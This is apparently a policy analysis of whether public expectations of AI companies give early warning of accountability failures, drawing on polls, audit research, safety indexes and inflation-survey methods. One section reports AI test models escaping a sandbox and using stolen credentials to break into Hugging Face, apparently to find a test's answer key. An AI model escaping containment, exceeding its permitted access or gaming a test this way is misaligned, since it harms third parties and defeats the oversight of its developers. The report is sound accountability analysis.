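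Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could delay the switch to safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose that a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, that self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them if everyone had one, and that programming the cars to minimize casualties would prevent another 5. If half of drivers would buy the unregulated car but only a fifth would buy the regulated one, the unregulated car would prevent 450 deaths a year and the regulated one 181.

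People gave these answers in 2015 about cars they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Making chatbots safer also rarely requires customers to risk their lives. But chatbots have a milder version of the problem. Users in OpenAI's trials seemed to like the update that flattered them, and a chatbot that told them they were wrong might have been less popular. So high use of a product is weak evidence that people approve of its maker's aims.

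### What "Do you use AI?" misses

Refusing to use AI is only one way to act on distrust. A yes-or-no question would miss most of the others:

| Response | Answer to "Do you use AI?" | A question that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI | No | Why don't you use it? |
| Limiting it to some tasks | Yes | What won't you use it for, and why? |
| Withholding data | Yes | What do you avoid telling it? |
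| Switching provider | Yes | Have you dropped a product because of what the company did? |
| Using it reluctantly at work | Yes | Would you use it if the choice were yours? |

People may have reasons other than distrust for not using AI. AIDAQ's *One in three uses AI at least once a week* reports that 44% of non-users in a German survey lacked trust in AI, but 54% relied on established tools such as search engines and 36% said they didn't need AI. Only 13% opposed it in principle. The Phoenix Center describes a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which employer restrictions and required training were the main barriers for people who didn't use ChatGPT. A worker whose employer blocks ChatGPT might think highly of OpenAI and still not use it.

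People who use chatbots may avoid using them for sensitive subjects. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Those differences don't measure distrust, because nearly everyone looks things up and many people don't need medical advice. In Elon's survey, 66% of users said they checked answers against other sources, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. A survey that asked only whether people use chatbots would count all of them as users.

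Withholding data is hard to detect because it leaves few traces. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and in KPMG's survey 86% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could opt out of having their data used. But *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through repeated sessions with a language model, found that they volunteered more information and felt closer to the model as the sessions went on, though it does not claim that one change caused the other. A survey of new users could therefore overestimate how careful people will be after a few months.

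The best behavioral data on how people react to an AI company's conduct are about switching between AI products. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT because OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that on February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before, and downloads of Claude rose by 51%.

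But the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on total use if few people normally uninstall an app. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) estimated that around 1% of ChatGPT's users joined the boycott. It also noted that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, so later losses weren't necessarily due to the deal.

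Switching from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't change the national rate of AI use. The people who switched may not have had low expectations of OpenAI. Customers who had always expected OpenAI to work with the military had less reason to leave when it did than those who had expected better and might have felt betrayed. The app data can't distinguish between these two groups, because nobody recorded customers' expectations beforehand.

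Many people also switch for ordinary reasons. In Elon's survey, 51% of users had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. YipitData (2026) followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the others. The boycott took place during that period and may explain some of the difference, but people with two subscriptions may also have cancelled one to save money.

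Reluctant use at work is the easiest response to mistake for approval. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, but some of them may have had little choice. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed 124 employees of a state transportation department before and after a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. The employees rated Copilot as less useful afterward, while most of their other views hardly changed. An employee who was disappointed with Copilot and wouldn't pay for it at home would still count as a user if the department kept it. To find such people, a survey would need to ask separately about use at home and at work, and ask who chose the product.

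## Do low expectations give warning of accountability failures?

Low expectations of AI developers warn of failures only if they come beforehand and are lower for the companies or promises that later fail. For example, a regulator might poll the public about five companies in January, and one of them might have a serious accident in July. If people rated all five equally badly in January, the poll would give the regulator no reason to inspect that company first. If its rating fell only in August, the drop would reflect the accident and come too late to warn the regulator.

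People could also be good at predicting whether a developer will break a commitment or cause harm, but poor at predicting whether anyone will hold it accountable. For example, someone who expects an AI company to have an accident might not expect a state to sue over it.

### The audit expectation gap

Accountants have studied a similar gap for about fifty years. Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, and the "audit expectation gap" is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. FutureLearn, an online course provider, traces the idea to a 1974 article by Liggio and a 1978 report by the Cohen Commission. The commission compared what the public thinks auditors should do with what auditors can reasonably do, so its definition leaves out auditors who do their jobs badly.

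In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter defined the audit expectation gap as the difference between what society expects of auditors and how well people think they perform. *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* describes the three parts of Porter's definition. Some of the gap comes from unreasonable expectations, such as wanting auditors to guarantee that a company has committed no fraud. Some comes from deficient standards, where auditors could reasonably do something but no law or professional rule requires it. The rest comes from deficient performance, where people think auditors do a required job badly.

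Porter's gap differs slightly from the expectation gap between "should" and "will," because perceived performance is a judgment about the present. Still, it separates complaints that call for different responses. A regulator can punish deficient performance under existing rules, but has to change the rules to fix deficient standards.

The auditing profession has tended to blame the gap on the public's misunderstanding of audits, according to a literature review by Reiner Quick. This explanation suits auditors because it implies that the public needs educating and auditors don't need to do more work. AI companies would have the same reason to blame public misunderstanding.

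There is little evidence that the gap gave anyone early warning. *Audit expectation*, published by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, dates the growth in criticism of auditors and lawsuits against them to the early 1970s, but Porter's first survey, in New Zealand, took place in 1989. The public may have been dissatisfied before the lawsuits began, but scandals and lawsuits may also have made people dissatisfied.

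Researchers measured the gap again in 1999, in New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal two years later, and Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002. The surveys came before the scandal, as a warning would, but they were about auditors in general, in other countries, so an American regulator could not have used them to single out Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

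ACCA, an international accountancy body, thinks the expectation gap in auditing hasn't narrowed since the term was first used. If the gap is always there, it can't show when a scandal is coming. ACCA also points out that the public may expect more of auditors as auditors become able to do more. If the same happens with AI, the gap could stay just as wide even if developers improve their safety testing every year.

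### A promise to pause

Several AI developers once pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. Porter's categories show how people could be disappointed by such a pledge for different reasons:

| Source of disappointment | What the public wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectation | A guarantee that no model will ever cause harm | No developer can provide one |
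| Deficient standard | A pause whenever safeguards are inadequate | The company's policy lets it continue if a rival does |
| Deficient performance | The pause that the company's policy requires | The company carries on anyway |

A company can move from the bottom row to the middle one without changing its conduct, by rewriting its policy so that the conduct no longer breaks a promise.

Developers have been rewriting these policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." The institute isn't neutral, because it published the 2023 open letter calling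 for a pause, but anyone can check the reported changes by comparing the old and new policies.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic, which revised its policy in 2026, argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

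If the companies are right, it was never reasonable to expect a single developer to pause. The panel evidently disagrees, since the index recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment. It is also hard to call the public unreasonable for expecting what the companies had promised. But the argument about rivals has some merit, because a company that loses its lead by pausing may also lose its influence over how others behave.

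The institute also reports that the same four developers used to ban military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Yet Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Someone who simply expected Anthropic to give way on military work would have predicted the reversal of its ban but not this refusal.

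No survey seems to have asked the public beforehand whether developers would keep their pledges to pause. Such a survey would have needed to specify which version of the policy counted. Anthropic changed its pledge, so a respondent who predicted that it would break the pledge could be scored as wrong if the prediction were judged against the revised version.

### Promises to the White House

The most systematic check on AI companies' promises covers an earlier set. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find security flaws. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company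 had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their coauthors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. If the rest of the paper is correct, the lower figure must be right. Each of the other five companies met at most two of the three indicators for this commitment, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

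Companies scored next lowest on rewarding people who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. The 92.2% score for labeling AI-generated audio and images overstates the companies' performance, because half of them didn't make models that produce either.

The 53% reflects what companies disclosed, so it isn't the share of promises they kept. Only the commitment on public reporting called for them to publish what they did, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it partnered with a child-safety group, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

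The lack of enforcement matters as much for accountability as the scores do. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. In many cases, outsiders can't tell whether a company broke a commitment or kept it without publishing the evidence.

### Does the public distrust the right companies?

If low expectations are a useful warning, people should think worst of the companies with the weakest safety practices. Two sets of ratings from the first half of 2026 allow a rough comparison. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives figures from the polling company Morning Consult, which asked Americans in March and April whether they trusted each brand "to do the right thing." The Future of Life Institute's panel graded companies on evidence up to June 3. Six companies appear in both:

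| Company | Safety score (4 is an A) | Trust minus distrust, all adults | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +8 | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | +9 | 58% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | +23 (Gemini) | 72% |
| Meta | 1.32 | +8 (Meta AI) | 56% |
| xAI | 0.65 | −2 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |

The xAI figures assume that 3% trust it a lot, the share needed for its answers to add up to 100%.

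The public trusted the two companies with failing safety grades least. Among all adults, the correlation between the trust and safety rankings is 0.64. But with only six companies, one in ten random orderings would match the safety ranking at least this well. Among people with an opinion, the correlation is 0.77, and about one in twenty random orderings would match it at least that well.

Even if the match isn't luck, people may not be judging safety. Americans may trust DeepSeek less because it is Chinese, and xAI less because Elon Musk founded it. Google may rate highly because people have used its search and email for decades. The rows for Google and Meta also compare public trust in a product with expert grades for a company.

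In Morning Consult's data, most adults had no opinion of Anthropic (73%) or xAI (80%). *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 74% of registered voters had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. So 20% of adults had an opinion of xAI, but only 15% of voters had heard of it. The samples differ, but some people probably rate companies they don't recognize.

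Anthropic came well ahead of OpenAI in another poll, the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks America's most visible companies by reputation. Anthropic was 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Between February 13 and March 3, people rated only companies they said they were familiar with (Axios, 2026), which may be why the gap is so much larger than in Morning Consult's figures for all adults. The two companies are in the same order as in the safety index, but a random ordering would match half the time. The poll's score also covers a company's business prospects and relevance, so it isn't a measure of expected safety.

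A good safety grade doesn't rule out accidents either. OpenAI had the highest White House score, came second in the safety index, and led the index's risk assessment category. It announced the break-in at Hugging Face the same month the index came out.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The test was supposed to take place in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, but the models got out by exploiting a software vulnerability.

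According to OpenAI, the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that they used stolen credentials to get in, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or the availability of its services.

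OpenAI made the break-in public on July 21. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states wanted an explanation (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September and sued on November 16.

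California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

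The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of its law on unfair business practices. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court counted 50 undisclosed incidents, the penalty would be $250,000 (50 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI, but if it counted a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion.

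It is too early to call the break-in an accountability failure, because a court may still hold OpenAI responsible. California sued within four months of the announcement, which is quick for a case like this. But the case may still be slow compared with AI development if OpenAI releases several new models before a judge rules.

### What the polls anticipated

Polls before July found some suspicion that AI companies cut corners. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, 31% said the companies put profit ahead of the public good, 31% said they were moving too fast, and 33% said they dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns about risk. Only 13% said the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm. Quinnipiac's poll on trust in AI companies' leaders can't count as a warning because it came in September, after the break-in.

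These suspicions fit the complaint fairly well, but fewer than a third of respondents chose from the list that companies put profit over the public good. The question was also about what companies do now, so respondents were not making a forecast. If the suspicions turn out to be right, they will be right about weak safeguards in general, but whether commercial pressure caused the weak safeguards at OpenAI is still in dispute.

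None of these polls asked about anything like what happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into another AI company to look for an answer key, apparently to do well on a test. People worried about misinformation, jobs and personal data. A respondent who thought OpenAI was greedy had no particular reason to expect a break-in of this kind.

The polls didn't anticipate the timing either. Suppose Kim correctly believes there is a 50% chance that at least one of five leading developers will have a serious accident within a year, but has no idea which one or when. If the risk is the same for every company and month, the chance that a given company has one in a given month is

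1 − 0.5^(1/60) ≈ 1.1%

Kim would feel vindicated in July, but a regulator who had asked Kim in June would have been given the same 1.1% figure for OpenAI as for everyone else.

Experts came closer, although they didn't predict the break-in. The safety index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying models widely within the company, instead of afterward. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. OpenAI's own staff probably had the best warning. If many of the 80 incidents came before July, they had far more specific evidence than any poll could have given a regulator.

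### Do cynics blame companies less?

Low expectations might even make accountability failures more likely. If everyone expects AI companies to behave badly, an accident may seem unremarkable, and a politician who ignores it may face no consequences.

That depends on which expectation people use as their standard. Say that Leo and Mina both give "prevent dangerous accidents" 7 out of 7 when rating what a developer should aim for. Leo predicts that the company's effort will deserve a 6, and Mina predicts a 2. After an accident, they agree that it deserved a 2. That score is 5 points below what they both think the company should have done. It is also 4 points below Leo's prediction, but it matches Mina's. Mina might therefore be just as angry as Leo without being surprised.

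Mina could even blame the company more. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same problem may sound like a fair explanation to someone who trusts the company and an excuse to someone who doesn't. But Mina might do less about it than Leo because she thinks complaining is pointless, and a survey that measured only blame would miss this.

We found no study that tests whether people who expect misconduct from AI developers blame them less when it happens. The closest evidence is that after the break-in, 15 states demanded answers within two weeks, even though public trust in AI companies was low. The pressure came from both parties, including Republican attorneys general in Iowa and Alabama and a Democratic one in California.

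This is weak evidence against the worry, because attorneys general can act whether or not voters are outraged. They are also elected in all three states, and suing an unpopular company could win votes. If so, public distrust of OpenAI may have made it easier to hold it to account. We would need to know how the same officials would have treated a company that people trusted.

An experiment could test the effect of low expectations on blame more directly. All participants would read about the same accident at a fictional developer. Half would first read that most of the public had expected the company to have an accident, and half that most had expected it to be safe. The researchers would then measure surprise, blame, support for punishment, and willingness to sign a petition. They should avoid telling participants that engineers had predicted the accident, since that would suggest the company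 had ignored a known danger and deserved more blame.

California is making that kind of argument against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. An accident that people saw coming may cause less outrage, but it is also harder to excuse. Polls would do little to support the state's case, since they show only that people thought badly of AI companies in general. Records of earlier incidents would show what OpenAI itself had reason to expect.

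## How could governments collect and use these predictions?

Central banks already survey the public regularly about its expectations for inflation, the rate at which prices rise, and they use the results even though the public's forecasts are often poor. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, questions about 1,200 heads of household every month for its *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)*. Each person takes part for up to a year, and newcomers replace those who leave. The bank spent six years developing the survey.

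Respondents give the percent chance that inflation over the next twelve months will fall within various ranges, such as 2% to 4% or 4% to 8%. The bank then calculates each person's expected rate. It uses the word "inflation" because some people think of the particular things they buy when asked about "prices".

In November 2026, the median household expected 3.5% inflation over the next year, down from 3.9% in October, according to Reuters' *NY Fed finds moderating expected inflation and anxiety over finances* (2026). Actual inflation over the year to October was 3.8%, which is close to the households' forecasts but covers a different period.

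Households usually overestimate future inflation. *A global survey of household perceptions and expectations* (D'Acunto, De Fiore and colleagues, 2025) covered about 1,000 people in each of 31 economies. In rich countries, households expected about twice as much inflation as professional forecasters did. On average across the countries analyzed, about one in five households expected inflation above 15%.

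Central banks pay attention to the public's inflation expectations even when they are mistaken, because people act on them. *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2025) reviews evidence that firms raise their prices when they expect higher inflation. A mistaken forecast of higher inflation can therefore help cause it.

Economists also correct for the bias by subtracting it. If households usually expect inflation to be 2 points higher than it turns out to be, an answer of 5% counts as 3%. Staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia make this kind of correction in *Inflation Expectations and the Last Mile of Disinflation* (2026). They note that household expectations have added little to the bank's forecasting models, but they still treated a rise in expectations as a sign that inflation might last longer than forecast.

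The size of the bias may not matter much. Andre, Schaffranka and Weber (2026) point out in *Upward bias in inflation perceptions persists* that households who say they expect 10% inflation don't spend as if they believed it. Their behavior depends more on whether their expectations have risen or fallen.

### What carries over to AI

A government could copy most of the method, including the percentages, the changing panel of respondents and the attention to changes over time, but it couldn't check the predictions in the same way. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank can compare households' old forecasts with what happened and learn how far off they usually are. Nobody publishes what AI developers aim for, so if the public gave a 60% chance that a company would put growth before safety, an official would have no record showing whether to read this as 60%, 30%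 or 90%.

Correcting for an average bias would also do little to help a regulator choose which company to inspect, because subtracting 20 points from every company's forecast leaves the companies in the same order.

People also have more direct experience of prices than of developers' decisions. Firms that expect inflation can cause it by raising their own prices, but ChatGPT users who expect OpenAI to break a promise can only respond to the decision, for example by leaving the service or voting for a stricter law.

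Two existing surveys come a little closer to the AI case. The New York Fed asks its panel three times a year about possible changes to taxes and government benefits, which politicians decide. D'Acunto and colleagues asked people what they thought their central bank's objectives were and what they wanted them to be. Comparing those two answers could show a gap between "is" and "should", but not between "will" and "should".

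### A survey about one promise

A regulator could avoid the problem of hidden aims by asking about conduct it can check. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to keep ads away from under-18s while it tests advertising in ChatGPT. A short survey about that pledge could have four questions:

| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| "Should" | Should OpenAI keep ads out of ChatGPT for users registered as under 18? (Yes, no, not sure) |
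| "Will" | What is the percent chance that OpenAI will show ads in ChatGPT to users registered as under 18 before January 1, 2028? (0 to 100, or don't know) |
| Other people's answers | Out of every 100 people taking this survey, how many will put that chance above 50%? |
| Demand for regulation | Would you support a law against showing ads to under-18s in chatbots if it meant that all users had to prove their age? |

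The regulator would publish its rule for resolving the forecast before the first interview. Each month, it might run 200 test accounts registered to 16-year-olds. It could then resolve the forecast as "yes" if at least five of them received an ad in the same month or if OpenAI announced ads for under-18s. Requiring five accounts would stop one software fault from deciding the result. The regulator would also record whether OpenAI had withdrawn its pledge first.

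The "should" answer is a yes or no and the "will" answer is a percentage, so the regulator couldn't subtract one from the other to get an expectation gap. It could instead report the average forecast among people who think OpenAI should keep the ads out. To measure the gap, it would have to ask how hard OpenAI should try and how hard it will try, both on the same seven-point scale, but then it couldn't score the forecasts for accuracy.

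The last question mentions a drawback of the law to avoid near-unanimous support.

A random half of the respondents would get the "should" question first, and the rest would get the "will" question first. In Hjortskov's experiment, an accompanying "should" question raised some people's "will" answers, and comparing the two halves would show whether that happens here too. With 600 people in each half and a standard deviation of 30 points, a difference of more than 3.4 points between the halves would occur by chance about one time in 20. The regulator would probably detect an order effect of 5 points but could easily miss one of 2 points.

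The regulator could also pay people for accurate forecasts. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) offered some participants $10 for a perfect inflation forecast and halved the bonus for each percentage point of error. Their average forecast was 2.7%, compared with 6.1% among people who got a flat fee. The paid forecasts also matched people's spending plans more closely. The researchers credit greater attention and effort. These would probably help less with predictions about OpenAI's ads, because there is less for a careful respondent to remember or look up. Payment also requires an outcome the regulator can verify, so it wouldn't work for questions about hidden aims.

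### Asking the same people again

If the average forecast rose from 40% to 50% between two surveys of different people, the second sample might just have included more pessimists. Interviewing the same people again shows whether individuals changed their minds, and whether those who became more pessimistic about the pledge were more likely to support the law later.

But taking part in a survey can change people's answers. Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, analyzed more than 950,000 responses to the European Central Bank's monthly survey. Other things being equal, people's inflation forecasts were about 2 percentage points lower at their twelfth interview than at their first. Better forecasting explained only about half of this drop, and some people seem to have put in less effort. Kim and Binder (2023) also found that repeat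 participants generally expected lower inflation.

Repeated interviews had no significant effect on people's forecasts of their own income, probably because they already knew a lot about it. Most people know little about OpenAI's advertising policy, so a question about it might prompt them to read the policy before the next round. Their forecasts might improve, but those forecasts would no longer represent the expectations of a public that hasn't read the policy.

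The regulator could measure this effect by adding new people each round and comparing their answers with those of experienced respondents on the same date. Interviewing people every three months instead of monthly might reduce fatigue.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The third survey question, about other people's answers, lets governments use a method that sometimes finds the right answer when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

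One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted on average, and the method correctly selected it.

Now suppose that 70% of respondents think a company will break a promise, and on average they predict that 85% of people will say so. The other 30% think the company will keep it, but predict that 75% will say it won't. The average prediction is

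0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 75% = 82%

Only 70% said the company would break its promise, less than the predicted 82%. "Keep" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, even though only 30% chose it.

To see why this might work, suppose that 90% of people would predict a breach if the company were going to break its promise, and 60% would if it were going to keep it. Most people are cynical either way, but some notice real clues. People who know these percentages but not what the company will do will expect between 60% and 90% of people to predict a breach. If only 60% do, that is fewer than expected, so the method correctly chooses "keep". Prelec and colleagues explain the method using a biased coin with the same percentages.

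In principle, the method could correct for cynicism that nearly everyone shares. In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. But those questions already had answers that some people could know.

The "surprisingly popular" method has done less well at predicting future events. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) had students predict the winners of 216 football games. The method got 51.4% right, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the method got 60.2% right and a majority vote got 59%, a difference of less than three games.

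The biggest problem in the AI case is that there may be no informed minority. Many Americans know the capital of Pennsylvania, but a sample of 1,200 is unlikely to include anyone who knows OpenAI's plans for advertising. The 30% who expect the company to keep its promise might just like ChatGPT. The method would still choose "keep" if people overestimated others' cynicism, which they might do after reading many headlines about distrust of AI companies.

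People could also game this method. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original version assumes people don't answer strategically. Someone who wanted "break" to win could predict that very few others would choose it, making its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment formula that rewards honest answers.

The method doesn't need a verifiable outcome, so a regulator could use it for a question about hidden aims, such as whether a company trains its chatbot to keep people talking. But the regulator couldn't check whether the chosen answer was right, and would do better to test the method first on dozens of promises that someone can check.

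### How much should an official change their mind?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will break a promise, and a survey then finds that most people expect it to. How much the official should revise that estimate depends on how often the public expects companies to break promises that they go on to keep.

Say that the public expects a breach in 80% of cases where a company breaks its promise and 70% of cases where it doesn't. Out of 100 promises, companies break 30, and the public expects 24 of those breaches. It also wrongly expects a breach of 49 of the 70 promises that companies keep. The probability that a company will break a promise that the public doubts is

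24 / (24 + 49) ≈ 33%

The survey has raised the official's estimate by only 3 points. If the public wrongly expected a breach in only 20% of the kept cases, or 14 promises, the probability would be

24 / (24 + 14) ≈ 63%

The public detects the same number of breaches in both examples but raises far fewer false alarms in the second. Its confidence that a company will keep a promise would also be more useful in the second example, where it would lower the official's estimate of the chance of a breach to about 10%, compared with 22% in the first.

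Nobody knows the real percentages for AI promises, and estimating them would take a long time. If the true false alarm rate were 70%, a regulator would need about 80 kept promises to estimate it to within 10 points with 95% confidence. It would need more if one scandal made people doubt many promises at once.

The calculation also assumes that the official learns something new from the survey. If the official settled on 30% after reading the same news as everyone else, the public's reaction to that news may add nothing. This may be one reason household expectations add so little to forecasts at Australia's central bank, which already has a lot of data on inflation.

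### Inspections, disclosure and public reaction

The public's predictions need to be most accurate when a regulator uses them to choose what to inspect. Suppose a regulator can check 10 of the 100 promises. If it chooses at random, it will find three breaches on average. If it chooses from the promises the public doubts, it will find an average of 3.3 in the first example and 6.3 in the second. The small gain in the first example might not justify the cost of the survey.

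A regulator that uses the survey this way should still inspect some promises at random. If it inspected only promises that the public doubted, it would find breaches only among those, and might wrongly conclude that the public had spotted every breach.

Governments could use less accurate predictions to decide what companies must disclose. If many people doubt a company's promise or answer "don't know", it might be worth making the company publish the evidence, even if the doubters are wrong. For its pledge about under-18s, OpenAI could report how many ads it showed to each age group. Such a rule would also start a regular public record, of the kind that exists for inflation but not for AI, which would make later forecasts easier to score. But companies and regulators shouldn't ignore subjects that few people would think to ask about, such as how a company protects its model weights.

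The survey would probably be most useful for anticipating the public's reaction, which depends on what people believe even if they are wrong. If the average forecast of a breach rose from 30% to 60% in three months, officials could prepare for complaints and calls for a new law. Repeated interviews could also show whether pessimists or people who had trusted the company react more strongly to a breach.

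### Manipulation, guessing and unpopular companies

If a poor survey result led to an inspection, a company might find it cheaper to improve its reputation than its conduct. Barcellos and Emett's experiment suggests that this could work, since quotations about social responsibility made people less cynical about the companies quoted. A rival or a campaign group could also try to make people more suspicious of the company. Random recruitment makes it hard to fill the sample with supporters, but it doesn't stop anyone from influencing the public.

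The regulator could limit manipulation a little by using the median answer instead of the average. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), people can manipulate many ways of combining judgments by answering strategically, but the median does better overall than the average. If forecasts were spread evenly between 0% and 80%, and a campaign persuaded a random 5% of people to answer 100%, both the average and the median would rise from 40%, the average to 43% and the median to about 42%. The median helps much more with inflation forecasts, because someone can answer 500%.

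Party politics could affect the answers even without an organized campaign. Coibion and Gorodnichenko report that the average difference between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations was about 2 percentage points at the start of Donald Trump's first term and 10 points at the start of his second. If an AI company became close to one party, forecasts of its conduct could also split by party. Publishing the results by party would at least reveal any such split.

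Many people would also be guessing. In Morning Consult's data, most adults had no opinion of Anthropic or xAI, so a regulator should let people answer "I don't know" rather than push them to choose a number. It could also give more weight to people who know more, but it should test their knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. In Rutchick and colleagues' study of predictions for 110 races in the 2018 American elections, a majority vote among self-described experts was right 77.3% of the time, slightly worse than the 79.1% for the whole sample.

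Giving more weight to knowledgeable people would make the results less useful for anticipating public reaction, because uninformed people also vote. The regulator could report one figure for everyone and another for people who passed the quiz.

A regulator could reasonably use the survey to decide what to investigate, but it shouldn't treat the answers as evidence that a company broke a promise, because a widely held belief can be false and a company can be unpopular without having done anything wrong. Before collecting the answers, the regulator should also publish how much weight it will give them, so that officials can't use a bad result as an excuse to pursue a company they already dislike.

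### Whistleblowers, audits and prediction markets

A survey is only one possible source of warning. The figures in this table are made up, but they show how different sources could affect an official who starts with a 30% estimate:

| Source | Warns if the company breaks its promise | Warns if it keeps it | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of a cynical public | 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
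| Whistleblower | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Audit | 70% | 5% | 86% | 12% |
| Prediction market | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

Whistleblowers can have the best information because they work at the company. But employees can lose their jobs for speaking out, and many breaches may have no whistleblower, so the lack of one lowers the estimate by only 4 points in the table.

Auditors can check a promise even if no employee comes forward, and a clean result is reassuring if they had full access. Audits are expensive, though, and can miss anything outside the standard the auditors were told to apply. A survey can cover many promises at once for much less money, but it can't directly verify what happens inside the company.

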